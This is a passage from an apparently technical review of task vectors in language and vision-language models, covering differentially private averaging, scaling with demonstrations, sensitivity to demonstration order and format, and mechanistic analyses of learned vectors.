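About half of the gain over the multimodal task vector comes from VizWiz, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 58.3% on Qwen-VL and from 52.5% to 60.6% on Idefics2. The average gain on the other four datasets was 2.8 points on Qwen-VL and 2.0 points on Idefics2. The classification figures in the first row match those Huang and colleagues report for prompts with one example of each class, so those prompts probably contained examples.

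Some baselines look too weak. Ma and colleagues report 54.6% for the four-shot prompt on OK-VQA with Qwen-VL, while the earlier paper reports 62.0%. The new vector's 61.9% beats only the lower figure. Ma and colleagues also report 49.8% on VizWiz for a 32-shot prompt with Qwen-VL. Including the query, that prompt would contain 33 images, which need 8,448 tokens and don't fit in the context window. The earlier paper reports the same 49.8% for 25 demonstrations, so the count of 32 is probably wrong. This doesn't affect the vector's 8.5-point lead over the longest prompt.

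On VizWiz, choosing heads by sensitivity raised Qwen-VL's accuracy from 35.2% to 49.2%, and clustering added another 9.1 points. Accuracy fell sharply once the method changed more than 300 heads. The search for heads took 88 seconds instead of 6,000. This 98.5% saving overstates the new method's advantage, because the older method does all its reinforcement learning during the search, while the new one does it afterwards, when it picks the candidates. Both methods used the same memory and time per query.

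### A private version

Demonstrations can contain medical scans or tax forms, and a user might get a model to reveal them. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) adapts multimodal task vectors to limit this risk. Differential privacy guarantees that a procedure's output hardly depends on any one record. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding or changing one record can make any outcome at most $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely, apart from a very small failure probability $\delta$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection.

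Averaging suits this guarantee because each record has only a small share in the result. For question-answering tasks, the procedure is as follows.

1. Split 900 private examples into 100 chunks of nine, so that no example is in two chunks. In each chunk, eight examples serve as demonstrations and one as the query.
2. Record the head outputs at the last token. If the outputs of a layer together have a length above 1, scale them down to 1.
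3. Average over the chunks and add random noise to every entry.
4. Choose the heads by reinforcement learning on public data of a similar kind, and inject the noisy averages as before.

The method adds noise once, and every later step uses only the noisy averages, so the model can answer any number of queries without weakening the privacy guarantee. Methods that protect the demonstrations token by token use more of the privacy budget as the prompt or answer gets longer, and a single image has hundreds of tokens.

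Ngong and colleagues calculate that one record can change the average over 32 layers by at most $\sqrt{32}/100 \approx 0.057$. If a chunk's outputs flipped to the opposite direction, the average would change by twice that, so the true privacy guarantee is probably weaker than the stated one. A variant without public data chooses among 12 sets of heads by a noisy vote, but those sets come from reinforcement learning on the private examples without any noise, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

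At $\varepsilon = 1$, Qwen-VL scored 50.4% on VizWiz, compared with 54.6% for the non-private vector. The researchers describe this as retaining 92% of the performance, which is the ratio of the two scores. The private vector keeps 15.0 of the 19.2 points that the non-private vector gains over the prompt without demonstrations, or 78%. At $\varepsilon = 5$, accuracy is close to that of the non-private vector. On OK-VQA and on questions about radiology images, the non-private vector itself gains only about two points on Qwen-VL, so the private vector has little gain to preserve.

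The amount of noise makes these results hard to interpret. The standard formula that the paper gives for the noise on each entry is

$$\sigma = \frac{0.057\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} \approx 0.27$$

with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Over a layer's 4,096 entries, this noise has a length of about 17, while the average underneath has a length of at most 1. The researchers used a tighter calculation that needs somewhat less noise, but the injected vector would still consist almost entirely of noise. Either the code adds less than the paper describes, or the model's gain depends very little on what the averages contain.

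Two other findings make the second possibility plausible. First, the noise is inversely proportional to the number of chunks, so going from 50 chunks to 1,000 should reduce it 20-fold, but accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 50.6%, although it varied a lot between runs. The variant without public data has one cell at 77.2%, far above the non-private vector, which must be an error. Second, on flowers, the private vector scored 96.2% and the non-private one 76.8%. The paper's explanation is that scaling down and adding noise suppress extreme activations. Alternatively, reinforcement learning, which chooses the heads after the noise is added, may mainly find heads that the model does better without. Injecting pure noise at the chosen heads would test this directly.

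### Larger sets of demonstrations in text models

Li and colleagues tested I2CL with five to thousands of demonstrations. Few-shot prompting's accuracy peaked at around five demonstrations, and adding more didn't reliably help. I2CL surpassed few-shot prompting with a modest number of demonstrations and maintained its accuracy with hundreds or thousands. They show these results only in a chart.

Extra demonstrations also give I2CL's scalars more labels to train on, and the random-label test suggests that labels matter mainly for this training. The curve may therefore mostly reflect supervised learning from more labels, rather than how many demonstrations an average can hold. Training also takes longer with more examples, since every pass goes through all of them.

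Another way to fit more into the context window is to train a separate compressor on large amounts of outside text. The compressor then shortens any prompt to a few tokens or cached vectors. With Llama 2 7B on the nine classification tasks, three published compressors (AutoCompressors, ICAE and CEPE) averaged 64% to 65%, compared with 75.1% for I2CL and 58.1% for the zero-shot prompt. Li and colleagues don't claim that I2CL is better in general, since the compressors are meant for very long documents.

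The state vector has its own scheme for large sets of demonstrations, which is meant to do more than take an average.

1. Divide them into ten groups of ten. In each group, use one example as the dummy query and the other nine as demonstrations, and extract a state vector at the last arrow.
2. Put the ten dummy queries, now with their correct answers, into a new prompt of ten demonstrations, followed by another dummy query.
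3. Run the model on this prompt, but replace the attention outputs at each demonstration's arrow with the state vector of its group. Each of the ten arrows then carries the result of a whole group.
4. Extract the state vector at the final arrow and use it for new queries.

The model's own attention combines the groups in step 3, so it can in principle weight some groups more than others. Li and colleagues compared this with simply averaging the group vectors, using 10 to 100 examples, two models and four tasks. Both approaches started below the few-shot prompt and improved as the number of examples grew. The two-stage scheme did worse than averaging with few examples but better with many. The paper gives these results only as curves and doesn't report results for either approach with the optimisation steps added.

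For most of the 12 datasets in the paper, 100 demonstrations would fit in a prompt, although the motivation for the scheme is that they are usually too long. These datasets pair single words or short names, and 100 such pairs take well under a thousand tokens. The paper could have compared its method with a 100-shot prompt on these tasks.

### Many short prompts or one long one

The limits of averaging are easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose that a prompt with $N$ demonstrations gives a head the output $\boldsymbol{\theta}_N + \mathbf{e}_t$, where $\boldsymbol{\theta}_N$ is what all such prompts have in common and $\mathbf{e}_t$ depends on the particular examples. Averaging over $T$ prompts gives

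$$\boldsymbol{\theta}_N + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{e}_t$$

The second term shrinks as $T$ grows, but the first stays at $\boldsymbol{\theta}_N$ instead of becoming $\boldsymbol{\theta}_{NT}$. This doesn't matter if the model can infer the rule from four demonstrations. But if it needs 20, a hundred four-shot prompts give a very precise average of states in which the model hasn't inferred the rule.

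If this explanation is right, longer prompts should keep improving the vector for as long as they improve ordinary prompting, while adding more prompts should eventually stop helping. Huang and colleagues report results for enough settings with Qwen-VL on VizWiz to check this.

| Demonstrations per prompt | Ordinary prompt | Vector from 100 prompts | Vector from 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.0% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
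| 8 | 44.3% | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 49.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| 25 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 51.4% |

With 100 prompts, accuracy rises with each increase in demonstrations per prompt, as the ordinary prompt's does. Doubling to 200 prompts raises accuracy by 3.1 points with four demonstrations per prompt, 1.4 with eight and 0.2 with 20, but lowers it by 5.0 points with 25. The last two rows seem to be single runs, so the drop could be chance, though Ma and colleagues also found that their vector got worse when they used too many prompts or too many demonstrations in each. With 800 demonstrations in total, 100 prompts of eight gave 50.4% and 200 prompts of four gave 48.3%.

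The context window therefore still limits the vector by limiting the prompts it comes from. The best result in the table needs 25-shot prompts, the longest that the hardware could run. The vector from 100 prompts also beats the ordinary prompt of the same length by three to seven points, so something other than prompt length contributes.

The advantage of task vectors may not come from the extra demonstrations. Huang and colleagues built a vector for VILA from one prompt with four demonstrations. It scored 57.4% on VizWiz and 40.0% on OK-VQA, close to the 55.2% and 40.6% scored by a vector built from 100 such prompts. The four-shot prompt alone scored 39.3% and 35.6%. A vector extracted from four demonstrations can't contain more information about them than the prompt did, so the 18-point advantage on VizWiz must come from something else, most likely the 100 labelled examples used to choose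 the heads.

VizWiz makes such gains easier. Some of its questions can't be answered because the photograph is blurred or misses the object, and the correct response is then "unanswerable". Choosing heads that make the model give this response about as often as it should would raise accuracy without conveying anything about the photographs. Overall accuracy doesn't separate this effect from better answers to the other questions. Fine-tuning Qwen-VL on the same number of examples raised VizWiz accuracy to 62.0%, so the labels contain a good deal of information that the vector doesn't capture. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on OK-VQA fell from 58.6% to 25.1%, which suggests that part of what it learned was specific to VizWiz.

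On flowers, accuracy with the vector improved between 20 and 100 examples but did not improve further with up to 500. The task of telling two species apart from one picture of each is the same for every pair of species, and 100 examples were apparently enough to identify it.

In the only direct comparison with a long prompt, which uses text, Huang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 10 word pairs in the prompt, 400 word pairs in the prompt, or a vector made from 100 prompts of four pairs each.

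| Method | English to Spanish | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations in the prompt | 65.2% | 56.0% |
| 400 demonstrations in the prompt | 68.5% | 57.6% |
| Vector from 100 prompts of four | 76.7% | 61.7% |

The vector scores clearly higher, but the long prompt gains only 3.3 and 1.6 points from 390 extra demonstrations. Ten pairs are enough to show that the task is translation, and the remaining errors are mostly words that the model can't translate or match, which more examples of other words won't fix. The vector also benefited from the labelled examples used to choose its heads. These two tasks are therefore a poor test of whether an average can replace a long prompt. A task that the model learns only after dozens of demonstrations, such as sorting items into categories with arbitrary names, would be a much better test.

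## Whether task vectors reduce sensitivity to the choice, order and format of demonstrations

The accuracy of a few-shot prompt depends on details that have little to do with the task, such as the choice and order of demonstrations and the wording of the template. *Calibrate before use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described two causes, a bias towards the label that appears most often in the prompt and a bias towards the label that appears last. *Fantastically ordered prompts and where to find them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) showed that order alone can change accuracy a great deal, and proposed searching for a good order. Some developers of task vectors claim that their vectors avoid much of this sensitivity.

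### How much few-shot accuracy varies

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, tried every order of two to five demonstrations (120 orders for five) on SST-2 film reviews with two Llama 2 models. On both models, the worst order scored close to random guessing and the best scored far above the average.

These prompts were weak to begin with, though. Llama 2 7B reached 54.9% accuracy on SST-2 with four demonstrations, whereas it reached 94.4% with ten in the I2CL experiments. If the four reviews were drawn without regard to their labels, all four would share one label about one time in eight. Li and colleagues, who developed I2CL, used equal numbers of demonstrations per class to avoid this. Order probably matters less in a balanced prompt.

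*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives a better picture of newer models and reports how much accuracy varies between its five sets of demonstrations for each task. The figures are almost certainly standard deviations, because the few-shot results appear in two tables whose deviations differ by a factor of about 0.89, the ratio between the population and sample formulas for five numbers. Averaged over the eight classification tasks, the few-shot deviation was 4.1 points on Llama 2 7B, 2.7 on Llama 2 13B, 3.2 on Llama 3.1 8B, 1.3 on Qwen2.5 7B and 1.6 on Qwen3 8B.

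The variation is concentrated in a few tasks. On film reviews it was about one point or less on every model, but on hate speech it reached 9.0 points on Llama 2 7B and 8.1 on Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models also vary much more on some tasks than on others. Qwen2.5 72B, with ten demonstrations on most tasks, varied by less than two points on seven of the eight tasks but by 7.1 points on question types.

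### Order

Whether a vector depends on the order of the demonstrations follows from how researchers extract it. Take a positive and a negative review as the two demonstrations. Suppose that, read alone, the positive review leaves an activation of +2 (towards "positive") and the negative one leaves −2. Running them separately and averaging gives

$$\frac{2 + (-2)}{2} = \frac{(-2) + 2}{2} = 0$$

in either order. In one long prompt, the last token may attend more to the nearer demonstration, say with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The result is then

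$$0.25(2) + 0.75(-2) = -1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.25(-2) + 0.75(2) = 1$$

depending on which review comes first. The first vector would push every query towards "negative" and the second would push every query towards "positive". In a real model the demonstrations' own activations change as well, because the second review's tokens can attend to the first review but not the other way round.

I2CL runs each demonstration separately, so its stored averages are the same in any order. The loss used to fit its scalars is a plain average over the demonstrations, so order can matter only through details of the training, such as how examples are grouped into batches. Hendel and colleagues' task vector and the linear-map task vector both come from one long prompt, so they depend on the order of its demonstrations. The state vector with momentum depends on order by design, since it gives the last arrow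 far more weight than the others. Function vectors average over 100 prompts with different demonstrations in many orders, which reduces the effect of order but doesn't remove it. A learned task vector uses no demonstrations, though the training data and the random draws during training may affect it.

Zhang and colleagues' Batch-ICL removes the effect of order while still letting the model process the real query alongside each demonstration.

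1. Build one prompt per demonstration, each containing that demonstration and the query, and run the model on all of them.
2. At a chosen layer, average the activations at the last token over these runs.
3. Run the model on the query alone and replace its activation at that layer with the average.

The researchers chose the layer using 300 labelled examples per task. On SST-2, Batch-ICL beat 60% to 90% of the possible orders of an ordinary prompt, whereas a typical order would beat about half. Its advantage was largest with three demonstrations, and with two or three it beat even the best order on average. With five, it beat 64% of the orders on Llama 2 7B and 60% on Llama 2 13B.

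It also varied less between draws of four demonstrations. Averaged over five classification datasets, the standard deviation fell from 5.9 to 3.2 points on the 7B model and from 8.6 to 4.1 on the 13B model. Part of this drop may come from the model giving the same answer to nearly every question. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the 7B model scored 66.9% with a deviation of only 0.5. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about the same and vary just as little. Without MRPC, the average deviation on the 7B model fell only from 4.7 to 3.9 points, and on SST-2 it rose from 6.4 to 9.2.

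The method of Lu and colleagues searches for a good order of demonstrations. Batch-ICL was more accurate than this method on four of the five datasets with the 7B model, but on only two with the 13B model.

Zhang and colleagues explain order sensitivity by comparing a prompt to training on one example at a time, where each update depends on the ones before it. Batch-ICL then corresponds to training on a batch. This comparison has the same weakness as the gradient-descent account of the state vector, and there is a simpler explanation. Accuracy with Batch-ICL jumped at a middle layer and stayed high up to the last layer, where averaging hidden states is nearly the same as averaging the label scores from several one-shot prompts. Averaged scores vary less than the scores from individual prompts.

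Batch-ICL saves less time than a stored vector, which takes about as long to run as a zero-shot prompt, because its average depends on the query and has to be recomputed each time. On news topics, Batch-ICL took 513 seconds, compared with 697 for the ordinary four-shot prompt.

Running the demonstrations separately also stops them from interacting. Zhang and colleagues tried to restore some interaction by feeding the averaged activation back into each one-shot run, processing one more layer and averaging again. The result still doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, ten such rounds raised the 7B model's accuracy from 58.8% to 67.8%. The gain suggests that interaction between demonstrations is useful, but its size is unreliable because the researchers chose the best layer separately for each test query, which requires knowing the answers.

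### Choice

A method unaffected by the order of demonstrations can still depend heavily on which ones are chosen. Li and colleagues tested this for I2CL by drawing 20 sets of random demonstrations in random orders and finding the set with the lowest few-shot accuracy on held-out data. When they used this set on the test data, few-shot accuracy fell by about 7 points and I2CL's accuracy fell by about 0.5.

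The comparison favours I2CL, because the researchers chose the set of examples that was worst for few-shot prompting. If a set's effect on few-shot prompting were unrelated to its effect on I2CL, I2CL would reach about its usual accuracy on the chosen set, even if its accuracy varied widely from set to set. A fair test would also compare the methods on I2CL's worst set among the 20. The choice and order of the examples changed together, so the chosen set may have been bad only because of its order, which I2CL ignores by construction.

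The standard deviations in the paper's main results suggest that I2CL is no steadier than few-shot prompting. Over five random seeds on nine tasks with Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation averaged 3.0 points for I2CL and 2.6 for few-shot prompting, and I2CL varied more on five of the nine tasks. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the worst of 20 demonstration sets would score on average about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, which is more than 5 points for I2CL. This is a rough estimate, since I2CL's deviation also reflects the random noise used in fitting.

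Li and colleagues suggest that I2CL extracts features of the task that don't depend on surface details, and point out that context vectors from different demonstration sets cluster tightly by task when plotted in two dimensions. But the plot shows only that vectors for the same task differ less than vectors for different tasks. Small differences within a cluster can still change many answers when queries are close to the boundary between two labels.

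The test does show that a set of demonstrations that makes a poor prompt doesn't necessarily make a poor context vector. This is useful to someone whose only set works badly as a prompt.

### Steady because it does little

The benchmark allows a wider comparison because it reports deviations for every method. The table gives their averages over the eight tasks.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | All four |
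|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2CL, not fitted | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Function vector | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Few-shot prompt | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| State vector, averaged | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mean-activation task vector | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| I2CL, fitted | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Linear-map task vector | 3.6 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

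Only two methods are clearly steadier than the few-shot prompt, and they recovered the least of its accuracy gain, while the two that recovered the most vary the most. The zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, so its deviation is zero, and any method that barely changes the model's zero-shot answers will also look robust. Unfitted I2CL adds so little of its stored averages that the choice of demonstrations hardly matters.

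When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 50.0% with the function vector in all five draws, presumably because it gave every sentence the same label. The few-shot prompt is preferable here even though its scores varied more, since it scored 82.3% with a deviation of 7.1.

Fitting I2CL's scalars raises its deviation on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.4 to 3.2 points, about the same as the few-shot prompt's. The stored averages may well be insensitive to the choice of examples, but the scalars are fitted to the labels of about 30 examples, so they change with the choice of examples. Training on the demonstrations removes sensitivity to the prompt but makes a method sensitive to its training set.

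The linear map's results varied more than the prompt's on all the models in the table except Llama 2 13B. In classifying sentences as subjective or objective with Llama 3.1 8B, the map's deviation was 11.4 points and the prompt's was 5.3. Five draws give only a rough estimate of a deviation, so this gap could be chance, but the pattern across models and tasks is less likely to be.

This is probably because the linear map learns to copy the predictions of one particular prompt, including its errors. The transfer experiment with Qwen2.5 supports this explanation. When the 7B model's map copied its own few-shot states, the deviation averaged 4.5 points. When it copied the few-shot scores of the 72B model, whose prompt was steadier (1.6 points, against 2.6 for the 7B model's), the deviation fell to 2.1.

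Llama 2 7B is the exception, with vectors giving steadier results than few-shot prompting. The deviation was 4.1 points for few-shot prompting, 2.8 for the linear map and 3.2 for fitted I2CL. Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on this model, and its few-shot results varied the most of the five models. Vectors may help most where few-shot results vary unusually widely.

Accuracy on an unlucky draw matters more to a user than the deviation. On the three newest models in the benchmark (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B), the few-shot prompt's average accuracy minus its average deviation is still higher than any vector method's average accuracy, so an unlucky prompt usually beats a typical vector.

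### Format

All of these vectors depend on the format of the demonstrations, although an average of separate runs does not depend on their order. Most come from a formatting token such as the arrow, and I2CL's stored averages, which come from the label, still depend on the template words before it.

This is probably why I2CL lost accuracy when Li and colleagues removed the template words from its demonstrations. Without the template, "positive" follows the review with nothing to mark it as the answer to a question about sentiment. Because this test removes the template instead of changing it, it doesn't show how well a vector transfers between templates. One could test that by building a vector from "Review: … Sentiment: …" and injecting it into a query that uses "Text: … Opinion: …".

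Results on word tasks suggest that some vectors still work when the wording changes. The state vector also worked on questions in plain English, and Todd and colleagues' function vector worked in ordinary prose. Brumley and colleagues found that in-context vectors were more sensitive to the style of the texts used to extract them.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) made a larger change of format by comparing function vectors from demonstrations with those from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used Todd and colleagues' procedure and about 50 tasks, but had to change two steps of the procedure.

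Llama 3.1 405B wrote many candidate instructions for each task, some short and some long, based on examples of the task. The researchers kept the five that worked best for each task and averaged the head outputs over 100 queries that the model answered correctly.

The researchers also changed how they chose the heads. Shuffling the answers in demonstrations hides the task, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced the instruction with text of similar length and probability that didn't describe the task. This was random text from the model, passages from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks. They then ranked the heads as Todd and colleagues had done and kept the top 20.

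Adding instruction vectors a third of the way up the model raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on the best models. They helped much less in prompts with ten shuffled demonstrations, where the vectors from demonstrations did better. Each vector did best in the kind of prompt the researchers chose its heads for. The selection method partly explains this difference, because they picked the demonstration heads for their ability to repair shuffled prompts.

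The two formats also shared only a minority of their heads. Of the 20 heads chosen for each format, seven were the same in each version of Llama 3.2 3B, base and instruction-tuned, and four were the same in each version of Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is more than chance, but most of the heads are specific to one format. Switching between short and long instructions, or between the three kinds of uninformative text, hardly changed the selection. The wording of an instruction seems to matter much less than whether the task comes as an instruction or as examples. However, this is a mild test, because keeping the five best instructions leaves out the wordings that the model handled badly.

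Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, choosing heads with one format (instructions or demonstrations) and recording their average outputs with the other. These were always less accurate than vectors that used the same format for both steps. Accuracy usually dropped less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations. With heads unrelated to either format, accuracy fell to the baseline or below, so heads chosen for the other format carry useful information.

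Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which could mean that they hold different information. But on some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention.

How well a format works for extraction also depends on the model's training. In OLMo 2 models released from several stages of training, demonstrations gave good vectors at every stage. Vectors from instructions were weaker in the base model and improved after supervised fine-tuning, and again after training on human preferences. Vectors from the instruction-tuned version substantially raised accuracy in three of the base models tested, so these models could evidently use such vectors even though they couldn't produce equally good ones from instructions.

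All of these experiments used one template, because Todd and colleagues had found that function vectors give consistent results across templates. Davidson and colleagues also left out a few classification tasks in which the model must know the expected form of the answer, which demonstrations show but a short instruction may not. A change of template should matter most in these tasks, because much of what a vector contributes to them is the choice of label words.

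Trained vectors are probably the most sensitive to a change of template, because gradient descent can fit them to regularities in the wording of the training queries. Testing Yang and colleagues' learned task vectors on reworded queries, without further training, would show how much their accuracy depends on that wording.

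## What the accuracy gains show about how a model represents a task

Researchers often treat an accurate task vector as evidence of how the model itself represents the task. That inference combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that some vector is enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency), that the model computes such a vector when it reads demonstrations (formation), and that its answers depend on that vector (reliance).

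Hendel and colleagues' equation, $T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta(S))$, combines the claims of sufficiency, formation and reliance. Sufficiency requires only that $f(x;\theta)$ gives the right answers for some $\theta$. Formation requires the model to compute $\theta(S)$ from the demonstrations $S$. Reliance is the equality itself, which holds only if the demonstrations affect the answer through $\theta(S)$ alone.

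Suppose that a later layer names a capital whenever two entries of the hidden state add up to more than 1. The demonstrations set those entries to (0, 2), and gradient descent finds the vector (2, 0). Either vector makes the layer name a capital, but the model forms only (0, 2). Now suppose that the demonstrations also put the same signal in the hidden state at the token "France", where a later attention head can read it. Erasing (0, 2) then wouldn't change the answer, so the model would form the vector without relying on it.

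### Which experiments test which claim

Injecting a vector into a zero-shot prompt tests whether the vector is sufficient for the model to do the task. If the vector is a copy of the model's few-shot activations, its success is also evidence that the model forms a representation of the task when it reads the examples. A learned task vector provides no such evidence, because it doesn't come from a few-shot run. I2CL and the weighted-head task vector provide partial evidence, because the model produces the components but training determines how they are combined.

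To test whether a model relies on a task vector, one has to interfere with a few-shot run. Hendel and colleagues injected the vector of one task into a prompt that demonstrated another, and the model mostly performed the injected task. This shows that an injected vector can override the demonstrations, which is slightly weaker than showing that the model normally depends on the vector it forms. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work in which in-context learning collapsed when researchers erased the outputs of the heads that make up the function vector. But those heads may also write other useful information, which the erasure would remove too.

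Another test is to stop the later layers from attending to the demonstrations. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* relates this idea to work by Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), who saved 45% of the computation in pre-trained models. If accuracy doesn't drop, the later layers no longer need the demonstrations. But the task information could still be spread over several of the query's tokens, so this test alone can't show that one vector holds it.

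### How attention heads use a learned vector

Yang and colleagues studied what happens to a learned task vector after injection. The matrix product $W_O W_V$, which determines what an attention head copies, is the head's OV circuit (for "output" and "value"). Adding $\theta$ to the last token's hidden state changes the output of a later head by

$$c_N\,W_O W_V\,\theta$$

where $c_N$ is the attention weight that the last token gives to itself. The formula ignores normalisation and keeps the attention weights fixed, although $\theta$ changes them too.

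To test whether the vector works mainly through this route, the researchers multiplied $\theta$ by the OV circuit of every head after the injection point and summed the results. They rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$ and injected it at the same layer in place of $\theta$. This restored much of the accuracy gain on Llama 3.1 8B. It also worked on four of the seven other models, but not on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B.

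The test only approximates what the heads do, because the researchers injected the whole sum at the start, so it passed through the same heads a second time. Adding each layer's share at that layer is closer to the real computation but gave lower accuracy, which they attribute to differences in the scale of hidden states between layers. The safest reading is that on some models the OV circuits turn one good task vector into another.

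An equivalent reconstruction from the MLPs recovered far less and added nothing to the reconstruction from the heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that the MLPs matter little here, but they computed each MLP's response to $\theta$ alone. Because MLPs aren't linear, this calculation misses any unit that responds only to $\theta$ and the query together.

The researchers then looked for the heads that matter most. They scored each head after the injection layer by

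$$|a| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\right|$$

where $a$ is the head's output and $p$ is the probability of the correct label. This estimates how much $p$ would change without the head. Setting the outputs of the top 10% of heads to zero (about 50 heads on Llama 3.1 8B) reduced accuracy far more than doing so for a random 10%. This held on all eight models, so it is more robust than the reconstruction.

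This result was likely from the start, because the selection score picks out heads whose removal should hurt accuracy. Some of these heads probably carry the content of the query, such as the sentiment of a review, which the model needs with or without a vector. Removing the same heads from an ordinary few-shot run would be more informative. If accuracy collapsed there too, the vector and the demonstrations would probably work through the same parts of the model.

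The position of these heads fits the formula. They cluster in the layers right after the injection, and on five of the eight models a second group appears near the end of the network. Randomly chosen heads give most of their attention to the first token of the prompt, a common pattern called an attention sink. The important heads attend more to the final tokens, where the vector is, and a head with $c_N$ close to zero could copy almost none of it.

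### From an early direction to the label words

Many nonlinear steps separate the injection from the output, but Yang and colleagues found that a single matrix can approximate their combined effect on the vector. On film reviews, they fitted a matrix $W$ so that

$$W\theta \approx \mathbf{h}'_{\text{final}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{final}}$$

where the right side is the change that the vector causes in the last token's final hidden state. For the fit, they added random noise to $\theta$, half as long as $\theta$ itself, because a single vector says nothing about how the matrix should treat other directions.

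They then used $W$ to build a new vector. If $\mathbf{w}_{\text{pos}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{neg}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for "positive" and "negative", the new vector is proportional to

$$W^\top(\mathbf{w}_{\text{pos}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{neg}})$$

Under $W$, this direction raises the two labels' combined score the most. When rescaled to the length of $\theta$, it matched the accuracy of $\theta$ at most injection layers, and it did so on the other models with a few exceptions.

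This reconstruction may be less independent of $\theta$ than it seems. If the final state changed by the same amount whatever the noise, every row of the best-fitting matrix would point along $\theta$, and the new vector would be $\theta$ again. The noise reduces this problem but may not remove it. The researchers prove a bound on the error, but the proof assumes many more noisy vectors than the 4,096 entries in the hidden state. They seem to have used one noisy vector per training prompt, and there were at most 872 prompts.

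If the linear account is right, the vector changes the final state in the same way for every review, which can only make the label words more likely and shift the balance between them. That is nearly enough for film reviews, because Llama 3.1 8B already judges them well without demonstrations when only the two labels are compared. The vector would then supply the form of the answer, while the model's ordinary processing of the review would supply the sentiment. Yang and colleagues ran this analysis only on film reviews, so it isn't known whether the account holds for antonyms or capitals.

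To compare layers, they split $W$ into a stretch, which changes lengths along certain directions, and a rotation, which changes only direction. Suppose the label words lie along (0, 1). An early vector of (3, 0) is at a right angle to that direction, and a quarter turn makes it (0, 3). A late vector of (0, 3) already points that way, so the remaining layers only have to lengthen it.

The fitted matrices follow this pattern. Applying only the rotation to early vectors moved them much closer to the label words. For late vectors, the rotation changed little and most of the effect came from the stretch. Multiplying a vector directly by the output matrix also shows which words it scores highest. On Llama 3 8B, the top-scoring words for a vector trained for layer 8 included fragments such as "tring" and "erk", while those for a vector trained for layer 24 included "positive" and "negative". On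 Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, the top-scoring words were mostly unrelated to the task even for late vectors.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the switch between the two kinds of behaviour came between layers 18 and 20 of 32. In an ordinary few-shot run, hidden states start to align with the label words at about the same depth. This is the paper's closest link between learned vectors and normal in-context learning, but it's indirect, because any method that makes the model answer with the label words must eventually move its hidden states towards them.

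Learned vectors in late layers seem to be a different kind of thing from function vectors. They push the model directly towards the label words, whereas function vectors hardly work in those layers. Two vectors can therefore both raise accuracy on a task without representing the same thing.

### Label words or the task?

Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each of their seven tasks and compared all 35. Vectors for the same task pointed in similar directions, though less consistently on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B than on the Llama 2 models. Vectors for different tasks were mostly dissimilar, except those for SNLI and RTE, the two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. Both use the labels "true" and "false", and SNLI also has "maybe".

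They then applied the SNLI vector to other tasks, along with the vector for capitals, a task that shares no labels with the rest. The table gives accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Vector trained on | Film reviews | Question type | RTE | SNLI | Capitals | First letter | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.00% | 0.00% | 46.21% | | 1.30% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Capitals | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.39% | 5.06% | | 2.33% | 0.00% |

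The researchers conclude that a vector's direction depends mainly on its label words, and that a vector transfers only between tasks whose labels overlap. The low scores are good evidence that these vectors are specific to their outputs. But besides sharing labels, SNLI and RTE are nearly the same task and have almost identically worded prompt templates, so any of the three could explain why their vectors are similar. Relabelling RTE with "yes" and "no" would separate the effect of the labels from the other two. The transfer accuracy is also no better than guessing between RTE's two labels.

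Another experiment shows that label words can't be a complete description. The researchers trained one vector to translate English into French ("dog" to "chien") and another to turn masculine words into feminine ones ("actor" to "actress"). The sum of the two vectors did substantially better on the combined task ("actor" to "actrice") than both the zero-shot and the few-shot prompt. "French" and "feminine" both describe a set of possible outputs, so this fits the idea that a vector selects the kind of answer. The model still has to find the word in that set that matches the query.

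### Moving the last hidden state

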